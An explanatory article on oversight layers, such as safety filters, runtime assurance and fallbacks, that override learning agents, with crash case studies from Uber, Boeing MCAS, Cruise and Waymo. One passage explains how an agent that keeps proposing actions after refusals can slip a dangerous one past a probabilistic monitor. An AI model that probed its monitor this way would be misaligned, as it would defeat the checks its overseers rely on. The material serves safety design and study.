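# When a safety layer should override a learning agent

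## What is being overridden, and by what

A learning agent is a program that keeps changing its behavior to score better at a task. Where its mistakes can do damage, engineers often add a simpler component, an *oversight layer*, which monitors the agent and can override it. For example, suppose a car is on a straight track that ends in a wall. A neural network controls the throttle and brake, and has learned by trial and error to reach a line near the wall as fast as it can. A fixed rule overrides the network and brakes as hard as possible if the car is about to be going too fast to stop before the wall. The network may well drive better than anything an engineer could write by hand, but nobody can tell from its weights what it will do at a speed it seldom met in training. Anyone can check the braking rule, although it could never drive the car by itself.

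### The agent and the parts of the layer

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For this car, it is the distance d to the wall and the speed v toward it. An *action* is what the controller commands at one step, here an acceleration between −1 (full braking) and +1 (full throttle). A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the network is an *adaptive policy* because its rule changes as it learns. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome, and it searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write that total as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *learning update* is one change to the policy based on the rewards so far, which in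 a network is a small change to the weights.

Nothing in this arrangement prevents the car from hitting the wall. A designer can subtract points for a crash, but a fast policy that occasionally crashes may still score higher than a safer one. The agent also has to crash before it learns about the penalty. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) objects to relying on reward alone for safety because such agents can be unsafe during training, especially at the start, and usually end up safer but with no guarantee.

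The oversight layer has three parts, in the breakdown that Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, drew from a review of the field. A *monitor* works out whether the proposed action is dangerous. A decision rule settles what to do about it. A *fallback* is the fixed behavior that takes over, which for the car is full braking. Hsu, Hu and Fisac argue that every correct layer of this kind relies on some fallback, even when its designers never wrote one down as a separate controller. (The fallback is one sort of *reference behavior*, a wider term for any fixed behavior that engineers hold the adaptive policy to or put in its place.)

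### Action, controller or update

An *override* replaces something the agent chose with something it did not choose. The smallest thing a safety layer can override is a single action. For example, the network outputs throttle, the layer brakes instead, and the network's choice applies again at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by how they change the action: some swap it for another one, some move it to the nearest safe action, and some let the agent pick only from safe actions. Shields, safety filters and command gates all override single actions. Shields use a model and a safety rule to block or replace unsafe actions, safety filters usually change an action as little as possible, and command gates check a language-model agent's command before it runs.

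A layer can instead take control away from the controller. For example, a car's braking system could take over and keep control until some condition for returning it is met. The Simplex architecture does this by switching from an unverified controller to a trusted one. This is not sharply distinct from overriding single actions, since a layer could also swap in the fallback for one step at a time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call a switch *latched* if it stays with the backup until a separate release condition is met, and *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the danger signal stops.

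The third target is the learned update. Suppose that after a night of training the network brakes later than it did yesterday. An *update gate* tests the new policy before it replaces the current one, and if the policy fails, yesterday's version keeps driving. Model reference adaptive control, in which engineers hold a self-adjusting controller to a fixed description of how the system should respond, is closest to this level, although it shapes the adjustments continuously instead of applying a single pass-or-fail test. An update gate cannot help a car already heading for the wall. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that revise their own learning, notes that going back to an old policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction.

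The literature uses these labels inconsistently. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses "runtime assurance" only for switching to a backup and "safety filter" only for small corrections, while Hobbs and colleagues use "runtime assurance" for both, and Hsu and colleagues use "safety filter" for both. Classifying a method by what it replaces, and for how long, is therefore more reliable than going by its name.

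### When a state is safe

The car's one safety rule is to stay on its side of the wall (d ≥ 0). The states that satisfy this rule make up the *constraint set*. Being in this set means only that the car is not breaking the rule now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It is in the constraint set, but no driver could prevent a crash. The *safe set* is the smaller set of states from which some available behavior can keep the system in the constraint set forever.

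For the car the safe set has an exact formula. Under full braking the speed falls by 1 each second, so the car stops after v seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/2. It stops in time if d is at least that much, which gives

2d ≥ v².

At d = 8, the fastest the car can go and still stop before the wall is v = 4. At v = 5 it needs a distance of 12.5 to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of 3 even with the brakes fully on.

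The monitor has to apply this test to the state the action leads to. In one example, each action lasts one second and a car starts at d = 8 and v = 3, which is safe because 16 is more than 9.

| Action for one second | New distance | New speed | 2d against v² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full throttle | 4.5 | 4 | 9 against 16 | Crash is now unavoidable |
| Coast | 5 | 3 | 10 against 9 | Still safe |
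| Full braking | 5.5 | 2 | 11 against 4 | Still safe |

All three actions start from the same safe state, and none makes the car touch the wall within the second. A monitor that only checked for broken rules would allow all three. The safety layer should override the throttle but allow coasting, even though coasting uses up nearly all the remaining room.

Braking doesn't change the margin 2d − v², which was 7 before the second of braking, is 7 after it, and stays at 7 until the car stops. So a car that begins in the safe set remains there under the fallback. Therefore, if the fallback would succeed at the start, and the layer passes an action only when the fallback would still succeed afterwards, the fallback is available at every later step.

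Finding a safe set is easy, but finding a large one is hard. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot that stands still in a free spot, which will never collide with anything but does nothing useful. The car's formula gives the largest possible safe set, because no behavior stops the car in less distance than full braking. For most real machines, nobody can compute the largest set. The computation required by the standard numerical method grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, and Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about six. Engineers mostly use a smaller safe set, so the layer steps in earlier than it needs to.

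### Overriding too much and too little

*Over-intervention*, or a false alarm, is overriding a choice that would have been acceptable. *Under-intervention*, or a missed detection, is failing to override a choice that leads to harm. A poor rule can make both errors. Suppose the layer brakes only when the car is within 10 units of the wall, whatever its speed. At d = 8 and v = 1, the car needs only half a unit to stop, but the rule brakes anyway. At d = 12 and v = 6, the car needs 18 units, but the rule doesn't brake until d = 10, by which point the car can't stop in time.

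A better monitor can still be more cautious than necessary. If the designer assumes brakes of half the real strength, the test becomes d ≥ v², and the speed limit at d = 8 falls from 4 to about 2.8. That layer intervenes whenever the exact one would, but it also overrides the car that was coasting harmlessly at 3. It is less *permissive*, meaning that it allows less of the behavior that is acceptable. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the permissiveness of three designs by the set of states in which each one passes the proposed action unchanged.

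Whether a missed intervention or a false one is worse depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast elevator doors, where the error to avoid is missing a person in the doorway, with the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which pulls the aircraft out of a dive when it is about to hit the ground. In a study of that system, one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. A layer that is switched off misses every danger, so false interventions can lead to missed ones, and any rule for when to override has to weigh the harm of each.

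### Why a simple layer can guard a complex agent

The test 2d ≥ v² does not depend on how well the network drives or what its objective is, so the monitor can be much simpler than the network. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting programs. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. They can still use the fast one by restricting it to rearranging the list, checking its output in a single pass, and running the slow program if the output is wrong or late. This works because checking that a list is in order is far easier than proving that the fast program will always put it in order.

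Physical control is harder in one respect, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha proposes checking where the command would take the system. If the simple controller could still handle the resulting state, the command may go ahead, whether or not it is correct. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a second controller built on the older control laws of the 747. The elaborate main flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that this second controller can manage.

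Hobbs and colleagues conclude that checking the layer gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when that controller changes. This is most of the layer's appeal for an agent that changes all the time. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out conditions under which it holds. The agent must be able to reach the motors only through the layer, the fallback must have its own proof of safety, and the whole set of actions that the layer would accept must, with high probability, contain no dangerous one.

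The last condition is stricter than it may look. Many layers test each proposed action separately, with a small chance of passing a bad one. An agent that proposes another action after every refusal has many chances to get a bad one through, even if it has no intent to cheat. If each test passes a bad action 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad proposals gets through is 40 percent. With fifty it is 92 percent. The car's layer avoids this problem because its test is exact arithmetic on a known state, so a bad action fails every time.

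### What the layer has to get right

That claim depends on both "known state" and "exact". The formula assumes that the brakes deliver a deceleration of 1. On a wet track where they deliver 0.5, a car at d = 8 and v = 4 needs a distance of 16 to stop, but the monitor still classifies its state as safe. Krasowski and colleagues give the general requirement that the layer's model may be cruder than the real system but must cover all of the system's safety-relevant behavior. If it does, the layer may block some safe actions but will never allow an unsafe one.

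Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested what happens when a safety filter's model is wrong. In a racing simulator, a learned driver on unfamiliar tracks crashed in 45 of 60 laps. With a safety filter that could fall back on braking, it never crashed at either a permissive or a cautious setting, though the cautious setting added about a second per lap. They then cut tire grip by roughly 40 percent without changing the filter's model. The driver crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive setting and in none with the cautious one. These are early results from one simulator, but they suggest that some over-intervention is worth accepting, because extra caution that prevents no additional crashes while the model is right can prevent them when it is wrong.

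The sensors matter as much as the model. Suppose the layer gets a single distance reading and no speed. At d = 8, a car doing 1 can coast for a second and a car doing 4 cannot, yet the two look identical, so the layer has to treat them alike. Wan and colleagues put a number on this. Let α be the chance that the layer lets the fast car coast and β the chance that it stops the slow one from coasting. Let δ measure how far the readings separate the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Then

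α + β + δ ≥ 1.

With δ = 0, a layer that never lets the fast car coast must always brake the slow car. No decision rule using a single distance reading can avoid this, but a second reading would let the layer calculate the car's speed.

Layers that work from camera images face the same limit less obviously, because a network first compresses the image and may discard information the layer needs. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) group recorded moves that look alike after compression and measure what fraction of the safe moves are in a group with a dangerous one. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least that fraction of the safe moves to avoid accepting any dangerous ones in the data.

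Wan and colleagues conclude that engineers can retrain or replace the agent without a new safety argument. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn from their own practice, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn that an accepted update can break the guard's assumptions. They want engineers to recheck those assumptions when they accept an update. Both groups can be right, because only some guards rely on evidence that depends on how the agent behaves. The braking formula holds for any driver, so nothing the network learns can invalidate it. But an update may invalidate the evidence for a monitor that engineers tuned on last month's driving. The filters that Mootz and colleagues study have a guaranteed limit on missed dangers only if the dangers in use resemble those in the tuning data, and an updated network may drive the car at speeds missing from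 that data.

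## Deciding when an override is worth its cost

Overriding an agent replaces one risk with another and usually reduces performance. Braking keeps the car away from the wall, but the car loses time and another car may hit it from behind. A short formula shows when an override is worthwhile.

### The cost threshold

Suppose the agent's proposed action causes an accident with probability p, and the fallback causes one with probability q. An accident costs H, and an override costs c in lost performance. Letting the action through has an expected cost of pH, and overriding it has an expected cost of qH + c. Overriding is therefore cheaper when

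p > q + c/H.

For example, suppose an accident costs 1,000,000, an override costs 50, and the fallback causes an accident once in 100,000 uses (q = 0.00001). Then c/H is 0.00005 and the threshold is 0.00006. At that probability, overriding the action and allowing it both have an expected cost of 60. The layer should therefore override an action with a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, even though the action would almost certainly have been harmless.

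A riskier fallback raises the threshold:

| Fallback's chance of an accident (q) | Override when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00006 |
| 0.001 | 0.00105 |
| 0.01 | 0.01005 |

In the first two rows, most of the threshold comes from lost performance. In the last row, nearly all of it comes from the fallback's own risk. There, the layer should let through an action with a 1 percent chance of disaster, because stopping it is just as dangerous.

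The formula treats all accidents as equally bad. When some are worse than others, each option needs its own figure for harm. A car at d = 8 and v = 5 will hit the wall whether it coasts or brakes, so p and q are both 1 and braking is not worth its cost under the formula. But the car hits at a speed of 5 if it coasts and 3 if it brakes. If the damage grows with the square of the speed, braking reduces it by 64 percent.

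The threshold doesn't limit total risk. An agent whose chance of causing an accident stayed just below 0.00006 per decision would have a better than 99 percent chance of causing at least one accident in 100,000 decisions. The rule allows this because, on the figures given, preventing those accidents would cost more than the accidents do. A designer who finds that unacceptable has probably set H too low.

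### Most alarms can be false and still worth acting on

A monitor usually reports only that an action looks dangerous, so the layer has to estimate p from how often such alarms are right. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 percent of dangerous decisions but raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 decisions, it will almost certainly catch the dangerous one, but it will also stop about 100 harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of its overrides are necessary.

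The monitor is worth using despite its many false alarms, because a 1 percent chance of an accident is more than 160 times the threshold of 0.00006. Over 100,000 decisions, the layer prevents about 990,000 units of harm on average. Its 101 overrides lose about 5,000 units of performance, and the fallback causes about 1,000 units of harm through accidents. The proportion of false alarms is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether a layer is worth having.

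The fallback matters much more. If q is 0.01, those 101 overrides cause about one accident, which is as many as they prevent. The layer is then slightly worse than having no layer, even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

The calculation also changes as the agent learns. If the agent becomes ten times safer and the monitor stays the same, about a tenth as many of the alarms are real. With the original fallback, acting on an alarm stops being worthwhile once real dangers are rarer than about one in 16 million decisions. Few designers could show that their agent is that safe, because such low rates are hard to measure.

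### When the probability is uncertain

Designers seldom know p. They may have several theories about how the world works, each with its own p, and some evidence about which is right. If they trust the weights they give the theories, they can use the weighted average of p. Suppose four theories have weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and only the last predicts any chance of an accident, 0.001. The average is 0.00002, so the layer lets the action through.

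In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts. They do this because the true theory is unknown and could be outweighed by the others if all the predictions were combined.

They rank the theories by their weight after the evidence so far and call a theory "plausible" if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The designer chooses α. With α = 0.1, only the first two theories in the example remain, the highest predicted harm is zero, and the layer allows the action. With α = 0.01, all four remain, the highest predicted harm is 0.001, and the layer overrides the action.

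The guarantee depends on how small α is. Let δ be the probability of a wrong bound that the designer will tolerate. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's weight before any evidence, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the true probability of harm. This holds even when the agent's changing behavior affects the data it sees, as it does for any learning agent. They also prove a simpler bound for independent data from a fixed source, which is valid after enough data, but the proof doesn't establish how much is needed.

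Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and starts with some weight. If every theory on the list assumes a dry track, no choice of α will make the layer account for a wet one. The record of past harm can also be misleading. A theory of when harm happens and a theory of when someone records it make identical predictions until the recording fails, so earlier evidence can't distinguish between them. A small enough α will probably keep both on the list, which would let the layer treat tampering with the record as a harm to avoid.

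A safety layer can be too cautious, and Bengio and colleagues measured this in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options whose payoffs depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and any payoff above a limit "exploded" and ended the game. There are 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 percent guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the layer rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the layer rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the layer did about as well as one that used the plain average.

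In this game the theorem guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001, so the settings that let the agent get much done probably had no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues list the overcaution as an open problem, along with finding the worst plausible theory quickly enough to use while the agent is running. For now the bound seems most useful where a wrong override does very little harm.

### How the F-16's ground-collision system sets its threshold

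Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system, overrides a human pilot rather than a learning agent, but its designers faced the same trade-off. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up, and then fly a working aircraft into the ground. The system repeatedly projects the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now. If that path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

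Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order is surprising for a collision-avoidance system, but report that it was critical to the system's acceptance. The order also makes sense given the threshold.

The "Do no harm" requirement keeps q low. The system must not start a recovery during aerial refueling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. With a broken navigation unit, for instance, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery. The "Do not interfere" requirement keeps c low. The system stays inactive during landings, and pilots can select smaller buffers for low flying or turn the system off. Only the third requirement covers acting when p is high.

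Interference was hard to define because fighter pilots often fly toward the ground on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles, speeds and loads, and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the maneuver was. The researchers measured how much longer the pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. Based on the results, they counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left, which is about 300 meters of flight at 400 knots.

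Earlier systems used height above the ground instead of time. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain that calculating the recovery path already takes into account how sharply a particular aircraft can pull up. The same time limit can therefore work for different aircraft.

Waiting until the last moment also improves the evidence. A steep dive with five seconds left is probably deliberate. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before the last 1.5 seconds, so a pilot who hasn't is probably in trouble. During the dive, p rises from very low to very high, while q stays low as long as the recovery still works. But waiting leaves a very small margin, and errors in the terrain map or the predicted path reduce it further.

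#### When pilots switch the layer off

The pilot warned that one false pull-up could lead others to switch the system off, and c does not include that cost. The layer in the earlier example saves about 984,000 per 100,000 decisions. Suppose each false alarm has a 1 percent chance of making the operators turn it off for the next 100,000 decisions. That adds about 9,800 to the cost of a false alarm, nearly 200 times the original 50. The threshold rises to about 0.0099, just above the 0.0098 chance that an alarm signals real danger, so overriding is no longer worth its cost. Ignoring the alarms would leave the agent unprotected, so the designer needs a monitor that raises fewer false ones.

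Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS and found that its avoidance of false alarms did the most to earn their trust. The pilots also liked two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches, so the recovery doesn't surprise them. This fits an earlier simulator experiment on avoiding collisions during parallel landing approaches. In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, Pritchett and Hansman found that people agreed with automatic alerts significantly more when the display was consistent with the alerts.

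Too much trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively, perhaps using the arrows to judge how low they can go. The safety layer would then make real dangers more frequent.

#### The record so far

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the branch of the US Air Force that runs its fighters. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system pulled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

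The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated and the system was still in service on F-16s in March 2026, so the total may have risen. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths that happen when a pilot flies into the ground. The count of saves is good evidence about the third requirement but weaker evidence about the second, because it doesn't include false pull-ups.

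### Two accidents with opposite errors

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the driving system did:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
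| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 | The system keeps reclassifying her, discarding her earlier positions each time |
| 1.5 | 44 | It plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | It recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The human operator starts to steer |

Uber added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary maneuvers. During that second the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, although she got no alert that the suppression had started. The NTSB accepts that a brief delay can be reasonable in a system still under development. But Uber's delay began only when avoiding a crash already required harder or more sudden braking than the system was allowed to use. Auto GCAS also waits, but only until just before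 its fallback would stop working.

Uber had also programmed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe. This rule wrongly treated all accidents as equal and ignored the chance that the pedestrian would move out of the way. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled to avoid conflicts between the systems, would have started only 1.4 seconds before impact. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

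Removing the delay alone would have helped much less. The system could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so in 1.2 seconds it would have slowed the car by roughly 8 mph. Uber later raised that limit, removed the delay and let the system brake to make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25.

The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS was a handling aid and not strictly an oversight layer, but it could override the pilots in the same way. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta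 Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, attributes the loss of control to a faulty sensor that was the only source of data for MCAS.

The earlier base-rate calculation assumed that false alarms come at random, but a broken sensor can cause repeated false alarms on the same flight. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent might therefore mean either occasional harmless interruptions or one flight in a thousand on which the layer repeatedly overrides the pilot. Boeing had not examined repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

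A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. If two monitors like the one in the earlier example must both raise an alarm to trigger an override, they catch 98 percent of real dangers instead of 99, but the false-alarm rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. About 91 percent of overrides are then necessary, up from 1 percent. Boeing made a similar change after the crash, so that MCAS acts only if both sensors agree. It also made wrongful overrides less dangerous by limiting MCAS to a single activation in response to a false reading, with a force that pilots can overcome using the control column.

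Both designs relied on a person to correct the machine's errors. Boeing assumed, following official guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. After a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the NTSB found that the pilots in the two accidents had not responded as the design assumed. Uber's operator was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but it criticized Uber for not guarding against inattention. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and people are worse at noticing failures in a system that seldom fails. When the fallback is a human supervisor, q may therefore rise as the agent improves.

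### Whether intervening is always the cautious choice

Overriding whenever in doubt is a good rule for a safety layer if the fallback is known to be safe. When q is close to zero and H is large, the threshold is so low that almost any doubt justifies an override. Elevator doors fit this description, as does Borquez and Fisac's cautious racing filter.

The advice fails when the same doubt applies to the fallback. Suppose a single sensor shows danger but may be broken. If it is working, letting the agent continue has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident and overriding has none. If it is broken, continuing is harmless and overriding has a 30 percent chance of causing an accident. Overriding is safer only if the chance that the sensor is broken is below 25 percent. A designer who uses the worst plausible value for p but assumes the fallback works will override every time.

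Bengio and colleagues' game doesn't test this problem, because a layer that rejected every action ended the game without harm. An aircraft in flight has no such option, and even a car that stops in traffic may cause an accident.

A layer can often do something between ignoring a possible danger and taking full control. Slowing down a little has a smaller q and c than an emergency stop, so less evidence is enough to justify it. Uber's system went more than four seconds without reliably identifying what it had detected near its lane. Easing off the throttle during that time would have done almost no harm if the road had been clear, and would have given the woman longer to cross.

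## Choosing a fallback that is safe to use

Even an excellent monitor doesn't make a system safer if the fallback causes as many accidents as the monitor prevents. The fallback has to work from every state in which the layer might use it. It also has to keep the system safe from then on, because the layer may never be able to hand control back. It must not create new dangers, and it should be simple enough for engineers to verify, since otherwise the layer replaces the agent with a controller they can't trust either.

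For the car and the wall, full braking meets all these requirements. On a real road it may not, because a layer that tracks only the distance and speed toward the wall can't account for a car close behind. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can rarely fit everything relevant to safety into one list of variables. They use the term *innocuity* for the requirement that no part of a design has an unacceptable effect on the rest of the system. For instance, an elevator that opened its doors in response to every fault would be dangerous between floors.

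### Backup sets

Most vehicles have states they can easily stay in without danger. A collection of such states is a *backup set*. For a car or a hovering drone, the backup set can be the states where it is at rest in a safe place. An airplane can't stop in midair, but it can circle high enough to clear the ground.

A spacecraft flying near another one can use an orbit as its fallback. In the standard equations for two spacecraft close together, certain elliptical paths carry one around the other repeatedly without thrust. Each ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, so the two spacecraft never come closer than half its width. If the rules are to stay at least 100 meters away and not to run out of fuel, every such ellipse at least 200 meters wide is safe.

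A backup set can be very thin. A slight error in speed takes a spacecraft off its ellipse, and a car that has stopped on a slope may roll. Engineers therefore want either a controller that steers the vehicle back to the set or a wider region around it that they have also shown to be safe.

A car has to move to be useful, so the layer uses the backup set, where the car is at rest, to help prove that other states are safe. Before passing an action, the layer simulates the fallback from the state the action would lead to. It passes the action if the simulated path breaks no safety rule and ends in the backup set. A few seconds of simulation are enough to prove safety for all later time, because the system can stay in the backup set indefinitely.

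The car in the earlier example starts at d = 8 and v = 3. If it coasts for a second, simulated braking then brings it to rest at d = 0.5, where it can stay. If it uses full throttle for that second instead, one second of simulated braking leaves it at d = 1 without hitting anything, so a layer that checked only for collisions during that braking would allow full throttle. But the car is still moving at 3, so it is not in the backup set and full throttle fails the test.

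The simulation also computes only some points along the path. If it checks a drone flying at 10 meters per second every half second, the points are 5 meters apart, and the drone could hit a pole between them. Hobbs and colleagues consider such sampling sufficient for most practical purposes. Where it isn't, engineers can use shorter time steps or require extra distance from obstacles.

### A larger set or a longer simulation

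Suppose the car has plenty of room, but the layer has time to simulate only three seconds of braking. It can't approve any speed above 3, because a faster car would still be moving when the simulation ended. Simulating six seconds would raise the limit to 6. Alternatively, engineers could enlarge the backup set. If they have already proved that a car moving at 2 or less can stop whenever it has at least 2 units of room, the simulation only has to show the car slowing to 2. A three-second simulation is then enough to approve a speed of 5.

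A longer simulation needs more computing while the car is moving, and its errors grow. If the brakes are 5 percent weaker than the model assumes, the car is 0.1 units closer to the wall than predicted after two seconds of braking and 2.5 units closer after ten. With a larger set, engineers do more of the work beforehand, when they have time to test it against weaker brakes. But a large set is often too hard to compute, and engineers may have to recompute even a smaller one if the obstacles move, whereas a simulation only needs the new positions. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that simple systems can rely on sets computed in advance, while complex ones have to rely more on simulation.

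### The Cruise robotaxi that moved after stopping

Neither method helps if the backup set is unsafe. Driverless cars usually fall back on stopping, preferably out of traffic, and the industry calls the result a *minimal risk condition*.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

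Cruise (2024) later gave California regulators an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the software should have made an emergency stop and kept the car there. Instead, the software started moving the car to the outermost lane because it had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from treating that lane as a place to stop.

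The collision detector used the software's estimate of the pedestrian's position, which was wrong at the moment of impact. The fallback, a pullover, therefore depended on the same faulty perception that had made caution necessary. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a check for broken components would not have prevented the pullover.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car should at least have needed permission from a remote operator before moving again. It had tracked the woman until just after the first vehicle hit her, which was reason enough to suspect that she was nearby. Remote operators connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. The dragging ended when one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, which triggered a second fallback that gradually stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have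 continued for up to 100 feet.

The car had already stopped, and the pullover set it moving again. A safety layer that treated the pullover like any other proposed action would have had to verify that the whole path was safe, including the space under the car.

### The Waymo cars that waited for an answer

Staying still until someone helps can also fail. On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars stood waiting at intersections.

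This fallback depended on quick answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. They failed this time because a single cause made many cars need help at once. Suppose a remote team can answer 10 requests a minute. Waits are short if 8 arrive each minute, but if 15 arrive, the backlog grows by 5 every minute. After an hour, 300 requests are unanswered and a new one has to wait half an hour.

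Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, though not all were at dark signals. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

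SFCTA, the county transportation agency, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 cars were in the area, so that is probably the number of stops. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. San Francisco told the regulator that its 911 dispatchers had also faced long waits when arranging help.

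One stationary car may be a minor nuisance, so testing the fallback on a single car would have missed most of the danger. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the road might have required moving them in a particular order. He adds that if the outage had cut off all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any remote help.

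Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. These changes should help in the next power failure, but they do less for other events that might confuse hundreds of cars at once, such as an earthquake.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

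It is unclear whether a car waiting in an intersection is in a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Koopman notes that the risk doesn't have to be minimal, despite the name. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) gives two definitions from the British standards body. In the January 2020 version, the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". The June version is closer to SAE's and only requires a stop made to reduce the risk.

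Stanford CIS (2022) distinguishes between the condition a car can attain and the one people should expect of it. The *attainable* condition takes into account the limits of the car's automated driving system. The *expected* condition allows for the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not for shortcomings in the driving system. For example, if the system cannot pull onto a shoulder, stopping in a lane may be the best it can attain, but if the steering works and the shoulder is empty, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. J3016 defined the term in the attainable sense, so a less capable system has an easier standard to meet.

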